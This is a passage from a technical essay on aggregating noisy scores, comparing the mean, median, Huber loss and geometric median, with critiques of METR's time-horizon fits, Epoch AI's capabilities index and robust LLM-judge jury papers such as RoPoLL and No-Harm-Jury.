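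The midpoint of two scores is a maximum-likelihood estimate of the true score under normal, Laplace and uniform noise, so someone with only two judges doesn't have to choose among the matching losses, which are squared, absolute and maximum error.

Gauss used this result in 1809 to justify assuming normal errors. Astronomers already trusted the mean, and the mean is the most likely value only when the noise is normal. This reasoning is circular as an argument for the mean, a problem his 1823 argument avoids.

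People can report a mean without believing that the noise is normal. A buyer who needs to know the total time saved, for example, has a reason to use the mean under any distribution. But someone who defends the mean as the most likely true value is making a claim about the noise that is false for most distributions.

### The cost of a wrong match

The Gauss–Markov theorem does not compare the mean with the median, but for large samples we can make the comparison directly.

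Among n scores, the number that fall above the true value typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2. The median has to move past that many scores to restore the balance. Near the true value there are about n × f(0) scores per point of the scale, so the median moves by about 1/(2√n × f(0)). Squaring this gives its variance:

variance of the median ≈ 1/(4n × f(0)²)

The median's precision therefore depends on how closely the scores cluster around the true value, and the tails hardly matter. The mean's variance is σ²/n, and σ² depends heavily on the tails because it is the average squared error. The table gives the variances of the median and the mean, each multiplied by n. The first three distributions have a variance of 1.

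| Noise | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | **1** | 1.57 |
| Laplace | 1 | **0.5** |
| Uniform | **1** | 3 |
| Cauchy (width 1) | infinite | **2.47** |

Under normal noise, the median of about 157 scores is as precise as the mean of 100. If the noise is Laplace, it takes the mean of 200 scores to match the precision of the median of 100.

The midrange is the riskiest choice. With 100 scores, its variance is about a seventeenth of the mean's if the noise is uniform, but about nine times the mean's if the noise is normal. It does badly under normal noise because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

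Cauchy noise has such heavy tails that averaging does not help at all. The chance of an error larger than x falls only in proportion to 1/x, so an error above 1,000x is a thousand times rarer than one above x. But a thousand scores are about a thousand times as likely as one score to include an error that large, and it shifts their mean by more than x. The mean of a thousand scores has exactly the same distribution as a single score, while the median keeps getting more accurate as scores are added.

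Scores between 0 and 10 can't have Cauchy noise, because no error can exceed 10 points. Their variance is finite, so averaging enough independent scores always helps. The warning applies to quantities without a natural limit, such as running times or the raw outputs of a reward model, and even these may have much lighter tails than Cauchy noise.

### Passes and failures

Many tests record only a pass (1) or a fail (0), and the median of such scores doesn't show the failure rate. Normal and Laplace distributions don't describe this noise because they allow any value, and these scores can only be 0 or 1.

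A biased coin is a better description. If a system passes each attempt with probability p, the likelihood of k passes in n attempts is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the loss is

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

This is logarithmic loss, also known as cross-entropy. Its slope is zero where k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/n. The best estimate is the share of attempts passed, so matching the loss to the noise again gives the mean.

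Squared error and logarithmic loss give the same estimate for a single task. They give different estimates when one formula has to fit many tasks, because the formula can't match every task exactly and the loss determines which misses matter most. Suppose a formula predicts success rates of 50% and 99.9% on two tasks, and the system achieves 60% and 90%. Both predictions are off by about ten points, so squared error penalizes them almost equally, at 0.0100 and 0.0098. Logarithmic loss penalizes the second miss about 18 times as much as the first, adding 0.37 per attempt rather than 0.02. The larger penalty is correct under the coin model, because a system that really passed 99.9% of the time would almost never fail one attempt in ten.

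### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement depends on this loss. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR describes the probability of success with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The formula is equivalent to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is 0.5.

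The data come from about 230 tasks, most of which each model attempts about eight times. For each model separately, METR finds the h and β that maximise

sum of w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task and w is the task's weight. Apart from the weights, this is the coin model's loss with the sign reversed. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4 instead of 16. The weights do not follow from the coin model, which would count every attempt equally. They reflect a judgement that similar tasks provide overlapping evidence.

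The coin model also assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, but in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are not. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent coin flips. METR allows for this in its confidence intervals by resampling whole task families, then tasks, then attempts, but it still fits the curve itself with the coin model.

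### A penalty is a prior

Statisticians often use regularisation, which adds to the loss a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from zero. This penalty also has a probabilistic meaning. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a parameter value after seeing the data is proportional to its likelihood multiplied by its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand). Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum of a loss for the data and a penalty for the prior. A normal prior centred on zero gives a penalty proportional to the square of the parameter, as a reply in *Why square errors?* notes.

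Suppose that before reading the judges' scores we expected a quality of about 5, and that this expectation was as uncertain as one judge's score. Under normal noise, we would minimise the sum of squared errors plus (t − 5)². The result is (28 + 5)/6 = 5.5, so the prior counts as a sixth judge who gave a 5. Doubling the penalty would be equivalent to adding a seventh judge who also gave a 5.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on β². The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the slope β is close to zero, which would mean that a task's length makes little difference to whether a model succeeds. METR calls the penalty a mistake and says that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated. The current version keeps the penalty but weights the data 10,000 times as heavily relative to it, so it no longer has any practical effect.

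The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. If a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and β is 1, its success rate falls to 50% at four hours. If β is 0.9, a curve through the same point reaches 50% at 4.7 hours, so a slope that is 10% too shallow makes the horizon 17% too long. For weak models, which fail most of the tasks, the shallower slope makes the horizon too short.

Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models but more on their 80% horizons. The change was well within the stated uncertainty. Before the correction, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729.

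### How far other models moved METR's results

The note also tests other modelling choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which in March 2026 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured. The suite contained no tasks longer than 30 hours to show at what length the model would stop succeeding, so the model's estimated horizon depended more on assumptions than any other model's did.

One test replaced every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. This happened because logarithmic loss heavily penalizes confident misses. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, where a steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success. Those few failures flatten the whole fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

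METR then fitted eleven alternatives. Several of them changed the curve or its slope:

- One gave all models the same slope.
- One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks.
- One used a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve.
- One used a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times.

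Another alternative gave repeated attempts at a task the same success rate, which could differ from the curve's prediction. Two others used squared error instead of logarithmic loss, one with the logistic curve and one with the Cauchy curve. The remaining four used no fixed formula for the curve, and the simplest took a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for most other models changed less than those for Opus 4.6. The author did not spend long on each alternative and warns that some may contain mistakes.

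METR compared the alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each model to the rest and checking its predictions against the results on the missing family. The model with a common slope predicted best under both squared error and logarithmic loss. METR had also tried penalties that pulled each slope towards the average slope instead of zero, and predictions kept improving as the penalty grew stronger. Strengthening this penalty indefinitely would make all the slopes equal, as in the common-slope model. A prior on the slope can therefore help, provided it is centred on a believable value.

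The original fit, with its mistaken penalty, predicted about as well as the corrected fit, the Weibull curve and the version with the 0.995 ceiling. The mistake changed some published horizons by a fifth, but nobody could have found it by comparing predictive accuracy.

None of these alternatives accounts for noise in the task lengths themselves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length. Where nobody has completed a task, METR relies on an expert's guess, and 80% of those guesses are within a factor of four. Guesses matter most for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, because a task can rank among the longest partly because its length was overestimated.

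METR tried to correct for this with a method called SIMEX, which adds more random noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected values are calculated from METR's corrected values and the percentage changes it reports.

| Model of success | 50% horizon, before | 50% horizon, after | 80% horizon, before | 80% horizon, after |
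|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic with common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The highest 50% horizon in the table is 43% above the lowest before the correction, and only 15% above it afterwards. Much of the apparent disagreement between the curves therefore came from a source of noise that was left out of all of them, which is good evidence for modelling the noise. The corrected values are still very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon increased by between 0% and 150%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

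The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. It often doubles or halves a horizon, and leaving out the small share of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Two ways of fitting Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

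score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The formula resembles METR's but doesn't require measuring how long the tasks take people. The fit estimates the difficulties along with the other parameters, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues minimised squared error with a squared penalty on the parameters, at a default strength of 0.1. On this view, that amounts to assuming normal noise of the same size everywhere on the scale and a normal prior on the parameters. The prior could matter because the fit has 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores.

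The assumption that all scores are equally noisy is doubtful. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on a 40-question benchmark has a standard deviation of about 8 points from the choice of questions alone. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with roughly 16,000 questions, the standard deviation is 0.4 points. Least squares gives both scores the same weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the underlying answers would be the same.

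They also tested whether the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values, follow a normal distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but three other tests did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is relatively insensitive to the tails, so residuals that look normal in the middle but have heavier tails could produce this pattern.

Their robustness checks varied the benchmarks, the reference points of the scale, the minimum number of benchmarks per model and the shape of the curve. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks, the median estimate of annual progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% had a mean squared error of 0.0095, about the same as the logistic curve's 0.0098. None of the checks changed the loss or the penalty, so they do not show how much the index depended on either.

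Epoch AI has since replaced both. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If the predicted score is μ, the standard deviation of the noise is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own σ_b, the standard deviation of its noise at a predicted score of 50%. For a benchmark with a σ_b of 10 points, the standard deviation shrinks to 2 points at a predicted score of 99%. A score five points below the prediction is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the scale, but near the top it is strong evidence of lower capability. Noisy benchmarks also get less weight than under least squares. But two halves of one benchmark would still count as independent evidence.

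The priors are explicit too. Capability and difficulty have flat priors from −50 to 50 on the scale used for fitting, and the data determine how much the slopes and noise levels vary between benchmarks. Epoch AI then reports the mean of the probability distribution for each model's capability, with a 90% interval. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the new index uses one loss to learn from the scores and another to choose the published number.

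Beta noise matches percentage scores better than constant normal noise, though the documentation does not compare the two fits. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside attempt to extend the index to several skills, keeps the beta noise but starts each curve at the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam.

### How many scores it takes to learn the noise

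METR and Epoch AI have hundreds or thousands of results to work with, but a panel of five judges gives only five scores, from which we can learn very little about the noise. The table shows how well four distributions fit the scores 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0, with the centre and width of each chosen to give the best fit.

| Noise | Most likely true value | Likelihood relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 7.2 |
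| Cauchy | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Laplace | 7 | 2.6 |
| Normal | 5.6 | 1 |

Uniform noise fits the five scores best, so someone who chose the loss by that fit would report 4. But hardly anyone would believe that a judge is as likely to be four points off as exactly right. Cauchy noise fits almost as well and gives an estimate three points away.

Even distinguishing normal from Laplace noise takes dozens of scores. If the noise is Laplace, each score adds an average of 0.072 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of Laplace. Odds of 20 to 1 require a log ratio of 3.0, which takes about 41 scores. If the noise is normal, each score adds an average of 0.048 in favour of normal, so the same odds take about 62 scores.

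The obvious remedy is to pool scores across answers. Five judges who score a thousand answers provide five thousand scores, and the gaps between judges on the same answer show the shape of the noise. This works only if the noise has a similar shape on easy and hard answers. Pooling also can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, because that bias shifts their scores together and leaves the gaps unchanged.

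Pooled data may also match none of the textbook distributions. The table-recognition judge, for example, often repeated its score exactly but was occasionally far off. Fitting its errors would take a distribution with one part for the exact repeats and another for the rare large errors, and the second part would have to be estimated from only a few cases.

With a small panel, the choice therefore rests partly on an assumption, and we can only estimate how much accuracy we would lose if it were wrong. For five scores, the median's variance is 43% higher than the mean's under normal noise, while the mean's is only 14% higher than the median's under Laplace noise. If those were the only two possibilities and equally plausible, the mean would be the safer choice. But with noise close to Cauchy, or contamination from a crashed judge, the mean could do worse than the median by far more than 14%.

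## The case for losses that limit outliers

Robust statistics is the study of methods that still work when some of the data are worthless. It suits small panels because it does not require knowing the distribution of the noise, which cannot be determined from five scores. Its users assume only that most scores are sound and that the rest could have any value, and they choose a loss function that limits how far any one score can move the aggregate.

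### Huber's contamination model

The statistician Peter Huber formalised this assumption in 1964. In his contamination model, a score comes from a sound distribution P, centred on the true value, with probability 1 − α. With probability α it comes from some other distribution Q:

score ~ (1 − α)P + αQ

Q can take any form. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies the model to juries and describes several examples. A judge may return malformed text, which the software records as a zero. It may rate everything near the top of the scale, or do well on one attribute and badly on another. The software may also misread an answer and record a number far outside the scale. Across the paper's 13 judges, unreadable answers made up 0.6% of the output on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of items.

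Suppose the true quality is 7, valid scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 20% of all scores are zeros from crashed judges. As the panel grows, the mean approaches 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so adding judges never removes the error. The median approaches 6.68. Half of all scores must lie below the median, and the zeros account for 20 of those 50 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the valid scores, which make up 80% of the total, so 30/80, or 37.5%, of the valid scores lie below the median. With 40% zeros, the mean approaches 4.2 and the median 6.03.

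The median is therefore biased too, but the spread of the sound scores limits its bias. Acharya and colleagues prove that every rule's worst-case error is at least some constant times σα/(1 − α), however many judges there are. Once α reaches one half, the bad scores can look like those of a sound panel centred on a different value, and no rule can determine which group is sound.

### The breakdown point

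The breakdown point of an aggregate is the smallest share of corrupted scores that can move it arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of N scores it is 1/N, because one extreme enough score can move the mean any distance. For the median of five scores it is 3/5, and for large panels it approaches one half.

The table shows what happens when judges crash one after another and the software records their scores as zeros. Without crashes, the five scores would be 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The first crash replaces a 7 with a zero, leaving 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0. The second replaces the 8, and the third replaces another 7. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

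| Crashed judges | Mean | Trimmed mean | Huber loss, threshold 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | **7** |
| 2 | 4 | 4.33 | **6** | **6** |
| 3 | **2.6** | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

With three crashes, the mean is closest to the truth. The median and the Huber loss follow the majority of scores, so they resist a minority of bad scores but give very inaccurate estimates when most scores are bad.

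The definition also assumes that scores can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 10, no aggregate can be more than 10 points off, so the breakdown point only shows roughly where a rule stops being useful.

### Huber loss

For a gap e and a threshold k, Huber loss is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ k, and k|e| − k²/2 otherwise

The slope of the loss measures how hard a score pulls on the estimate. Under squared error, the pull keeps growing with the gap between the score and the estimate, whereas under Huber loss it stops growing once the gap reaches k.

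With k = 1, the estimate for the five judges lies between 6 and 7. The 8 and the 0 are both more than a point away from any value in that range, so they pull the estimate equally in opposite directions and cancel. The estimate is therefore the mean of the other three scores, (6 + 7 + 7)/3 = 6.67. It would be the same if the 0 were −1,000.

Lowering the threshold moves the aggregate from the mean toward the median. The aggregate is 5.6 for any threshold of 5.6 or more, 6.5 for a threshold of 2, and 6.75 for a threshold of 0.5, and it approaches 7 as the threshold shrinks to zero.

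Huber proved that, with a suitable threshold, this loss gives the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. The proof assumes that the sound noise is normal and the contamination is symmetric around the true value but otherwise arbitrary. The threshold is about 1.14 standard deviations if we expect 10% contamination and 1.345 if we expect 6%. The next table shows large-sample variances multiplied by the number of scores. It uses a threshold of 1.345 and normal contamination with three times the standard deviation of the sound noise.

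| Contaminated share | Mean | Median | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **1** | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | **1.30** |

Compared with squared loss, Huber loss raises variance by 5% when every score is sound and lowers it by 28% when a tenth of the scores are faulty. People who match the loss to the noise can also arrive at Huber loss, because it equals −log f when the noise density f has a normal centre and Laplace tails.

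A threshold in standard deviations requires an estimate of the standard deviation, and outliers inflate the usual estimate. Statisticians often use the median distance from the median instead, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normal noise. For the five judges, the distances from the median are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 7, so the median distance is 1. The threshold becomes 1.345 × 1.48, or about 2, and the aggregate is 6.5. This estimate is fragile with so few scores. If the judge who gave 6 had given 7, the median distance would be zero.

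Some losses go further and level off completely, so a distant score doesn't affect the estimate. Squared error capped at 9 gives an estimate of 7 for our five judges. But the total loss has a second, shallower minimum at 0, where the crashed judge's score is treated as correct and the other four as outliers. An optimizer that starts near 0 can stop there. Huber loss avoids this problem because it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

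### Trimmed means and medians of means

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the scores at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one score at each end gives 6.67 for the five judges, the same as Huber loss with a threshold of 1, because trimming removes the 8 and the 0, and under Huber loss their pulls on the estimate cancel. The share is hard to choose because trimming too little keeps bad scores and trimming too much discards sound ones.

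The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended it in 2021 for reinforcement learning, where researchers often had only a few training runs for each game. A few games with very high scores could dominate the mean, while the median did not reflect how large most of the scores were. When the noise is normally distributed, the interquartile mean has 1.20 times the variance of the mean, compared with 1.57 times for the median.

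Several recent language model evaluations with a handful of scores per item, such as *DLawBench* and *Accelerate Bench*, use a plain median. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) takes the median of five judges' scores. With three scores, the choice between a median and a trimmed mean hardly matters, because dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves the median.

The median of means is meant for larger samples with heavy-tailed noise. It splits N scores into K equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If the scores are independent with variance σ², each group's average has variance σ²K/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, each average is off by more than 2σ√(K/N) at most a quarter of the time. The median is off by that much only if at least half of the averages are, which has a probability below e^(−K/8). With 400 scores in 40 groups, the error is below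 0.63σ with more than 99% probability, however heavy the tails are, as long as the variance is finite.

The method also tolerates contamination, since m bad scores can affect at most m groups. It helps little with a small panel, because groups of one give the ordinary median and larger groups make the result depend on how the judges are grouped. Splitting our judges' scores into {6, 7}, {7, 8} and {0} gives 6.5, while splitting them into {6, 0}, {7, 7} and {8} gives 7.

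### The geometric median

Judges often score several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judge's scores form a vector. One option is to take the median of each attribute separately, which gives the coordinate-wise median. Another is the geometric median, the point z with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' vectors:

minimise ‖y₁ − z‖ + ‖y₂ − z‖ + … + ‖yₙ − z‖

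With one attribute, this is the ordinary median. With several, every judge pulls on z with the same strength, however far it is from z, and z rests where the pulls cancel. The breakdown point is about one half because, if z were far from the sound judges, they would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and a minority could not cancel their pull.

No general formula gives the geometric median, but an algorithm that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937 finds it by repeated weighting:

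1. Start from the mean.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.
3. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the estimate lands on a judge's scores. For a typical jury the calculation takes microseconds.

Suppose the true scores on two attributes are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5. Two good judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a bad one gives (0, 5). The mean is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 from the truth. The coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), which is 0.71 away. To find the geometric median, we start at the mean and repeatedly reweight the judges. The estimate moves to (1.94, 3.06) after the first round and (2.09, 2.91) after the second, then settles at (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 from the truth. Over these rounds, the bad judge's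 share of the weight falls from 33% to 12%.

Acharya and colleagues use the same bad vector, (0, 5), to argue for the geometric median. They say a coordinate-wise rule cannot detect that the vector is bad, because each of its numbers is a permissible score. But a median can limit the effect of a bad score without detecting it. If three sound judges give (2, 2), (2.5, 3) and (3, 2.5), and the bad vector is included, the coordinate-wise median is 0.35 from the truth and the geometric median is 0.44 away. Which one is closer depends on where the sound judges' scores lie.

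The geometric median also depends on the units of each score. If all the vectors are rotated or shifted, the median rotates or shifts with them. But if evaluators scored correctness out of 100 and helpfulness out of 5, differences in correctness would largely determine almost every distance. The coordinate-wise median does not have this problem.

### Injecting bad scores into three-judge juries

The method that Acharya and colleagues call RoPoLL keeps a panel of judges but replaces the mean with the geometric median. They tested it with 13 open-weight judge models of 4 to 675 billion parameters, from which they formed four juries of three. The judges scored responses from three datasets:

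- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 responses that trained people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 responses that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3 has pairs of responses, and the target is a single number from −4 to 4 for how much better one response is than the other.

The HelpSteer 3 experiment used 100 items, although the preprint gives 2,017 in its description of the experiment and 100 in its table of the data. In a shorter workshop version, Acharya and colleagues describe a 100-item slice and plot 1,504 scores for it, which is what 16 judges would produce on 100 items if 6% of their answers were unreadable. The total of about 28,000 scores also fits only the smaller sample. With one attribute per item, the geometric median on HelpSteer 3 is the ordinary median, so results on this dataset provide little evidence about the geometric part of the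 method.

The researchers replaced each judge's score with a bad one at a fixed rate, from 0% to 50%. They used four kinds of bad score:

- Zeros put a 0 on every attribute, as when the software cannot read an answer.
- Inverted scores mirror the true score, so that a 4 becomes a 0.
- Cross-dimensional corruption sets each attribute to the minimum or maximum at random.
- Far outliers add 10 points to the true score, plus Cauchy noise twice as wide as the scale.

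They measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The last two rows of the table come from HelpSteer 2, with juries of 38 billion and 89 billion total parameters, respectively.

| Scores injected | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | RMSE higher by 0.01% to 6.4%, typically 0.9% |
| Unbiased normal noise | Slightly less accurate |
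| Zeros or inverted scores | Within about 0.3 points |
| Cross-dimensional, 30% | RMSE of 1.18, against about 1.45 |
| Far outliers, 40% | RMSE of about 9.2, against about 4,951 |

The cross-dimensional result is the best evidence for the geometric median, because both rules used the same three judges and the same bad scores. The error fell by 19% without extra judging. Acharya and colleagues also report that this jury beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters, which had an RMSE of 1.55. That comparison is less informative because 30% of the large judge's scores were also corrupted, with no other judge's scores to offset them, and even the mean of the small jury beat it.

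To test whether the geometric median helps only against systematic errors, the researchers replaced judges' scores with the true score plus unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All the rules became more accurate as the researchers replaced more scores, so the artificial noise was milder than the judges' real errors. The mean did slightly better than the geometric median, as theory predicts for normal noise.

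### "Unbounded" bias on a bounded scale

Acharya and colleagues argue against the mean mainly by proving that its bias is unbounded under any contamination, however many judges there are. They place one bad score at a distance from the truth that grows with the number of judges, which exactly cancels the effect of averaging.

An outlier can move the mean without limit only if scores can fall outside the permitted range. On a scale from 0 to 4, one bad judge out of three can move the mean by at most 4/3 of a point. One out of thirteen can move it by at most 0.31, so a larger jury helps against a single bad judge. If a fixed share α of all scores is bad, the bias does not shrink as the jury grows, but it cannot exceed 4α. The real judges produced no wildly out-of-range scores on HelpSteer 2, where every score lay between −1 and 4.

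The result for far outliers has the same weakness. RMSEs of 4,951 and 9.2 are both absurd on a scale from 0 to 4, where ignoring the judges and giving every response a 2 could never be more than 2 points off. Rejecting scores outside the range would work much better than either rule, since the chance that all five of a corrupted judge's numbers land inside it is roughly one in a million. The ratio between the two errors, about 540, also means little. The average square of Cauchy noise is infinite, so the mean's RMSE depends on the few largest draws and could be very different in a rerun.

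The geometric median does badly here because three judges are too few for so much corruption. If each score is bad with a probability of 40%, two or more of the three are bad in

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

of cases, and the bad judges then form a majority. At a rate of 30% this happens in 22% of cases, and at 10% in 3%.

Bad majorities may also better explain the small gap under zeros and inverted scores. The preprint attributes the gap to corruption that leaves the mean unchanged, but that requires the bad value to match the true score, and a zero usually does not. Suppose the true score is 3, sound judges give exactly 3, and 30% of scores are zeros. The mean then has an RMSE of 1.20 and the geometric median has 1.39. Two crashed judges agree perfectly, so the geometric median goes to 0, and RMSE penalises large errors heavily. Under cross-dimensional corruption, two bad judges agree on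 all five attributes only once in 32 times, so they rarely form a bloc. They agree on any one attribute half the time, which would explain why the coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on this kind of corruption but about as well on the others.

The theory guarantees little for such small juries. Acharya and colleagues bound the error of the geometric median with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where N is the number of judges and β must be below one half. For three judges, the guaranteed probability is at most 31%. They concede that the guarantee is vacuous for juries this small when errors are correlated. They also state that their upper and lower bounds both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but their upper bound contains no term that shrinks as judges are added.

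Whether to use the geometric median therefore depends on how often scores go wrong in practice. On HelpSteer 2, 0.6% of the judges' answers were unreadable, so about 1.8% of three-judge panels contain one. If the true score is around 3 and the jury's usual error is about 1 point, recording these answers as zeros would raise the mean's RMSE by about 0.9%. On clean scores, the geometric median's RMSE is typically higher than the mean's by about the same amount. Leaving out the unreadable answers would be better than either option, and the evaluator can do this because the software records each failure. The case for a robust rule is stronger for errors that nobody can detect, but Acharya and colleagues injected all their bad scores. They name a large test on naturally occurring failures as the most important next step.

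### What the median of five judges guarantees

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the ordinary median in *No-Harm-Jury* to screen medical answers. Ministral-14B answered 3,000 exam and research questions, and five judge models scored the 2,849 non-empty answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and psychological harm. The system takes the median score for each kind of harm and marks the answer as critical if any median reaches 0.4. It marked 13.4% of answers as critical on MedQA, a question set based on the US medical licensing exam, and 2.9% on PubMedQA, which covers research abstracts.

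The five judges differed widely. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm averaged 2.08 times the jury's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false information averaged 0.40 times that mean. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa argue that the median is robust to such judges. They claim that if at most two of the five are unreliable, the median of all five is guaranteed to equal the median of the other three.

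Two unreliable judges out of five can shift the median, but they cannot move it outside the range of the reliable scores. Suppose the three reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the two unreliable ones give 1.0. The median of the reliable scores is 0.2, and the median of all five is 0.3. The median could exceed the highest reliable score only if at least three of the five scores did, and there are only two unreliable judges. The same argument applies at the lower end.

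The difference matters because the system compares the median with a threshold of 0.4. If the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, two unreliable scores of 1.0 raise the median from 0.2 to 0.5, and the system marks a harmless answer as critical. If the reliable judges give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, two unreliable scores of 0 lower the median from 0.5 to 0.3, and the system misses a harmful answer. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa conclude that two unreliable judges cannot corrupt the verdict, but this is true only when all three reliable scores are on the same side of the threshold.

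Their software also reduces contamination before aggregation. When it cannot read a judge's score, it prompts the same judge again for a whole number from 0 to 10, and then for low, medium or high. These retries supplied 2.2% of all scores, and no judge failed every attempt. A drawback is that "high" becomes exactly 0.4, and three such answers are enough to mark a response as critical.

### When the outlier is right

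Robust rules rely on the sound judges being centred on the truth and the bad ones being in the minority. A case from *No-Harm-Jury* shows what can happen when this fails. A model was asked what had caused a fever, a rash and an enlarged liver and spleen in a girl who had returned from Indonesia. It named the bacterium that causes typhoid fever, which Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa describe as the textbook diagnosis. Four judges scored the answer from 0.5 to 0.7 for false information, mostly because it did not discuss other possibilities. Only one judge, the model that had written the answer, gave less than 0.4. The median was 0.6, so the system marked a probably correct answer as critical. Using the mean, 0.54, would have led to the same result.

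A robust rule cannot correct a bias that most judges share. On UltraFeedback, 12 of the 13 open-weight judges in Acharya and colleagues' study rated honesty higher than the GPT-4 reference did. The mean and median of the 13 biases are both 0.42 points.

The median can also suppress the scores of a judge that specialises in a rare problem. Nemotron-30B gave privacy scores 2.33 times the jury's mean, yet privacy triggered only one critical verdict among the 2,849 answers, because the other judges almost always gave scores near zero. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had no labels from physicians, so they could not tell whether the median had removed Nemotron's false alarms or its correct warnings.

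## The case for setting the loss by the cost of error

In *No-Harm-Jury*, the median suppressed Nemotron's privacy warnings. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how bad a missed privacy violation is compared with a false alarm. On the decision-theoretic view, the loss function should reflect how bad each error is, and the best aggregate is the number with the lowest expected loss for whoever uses it.

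### When overstating safety costs four times as much

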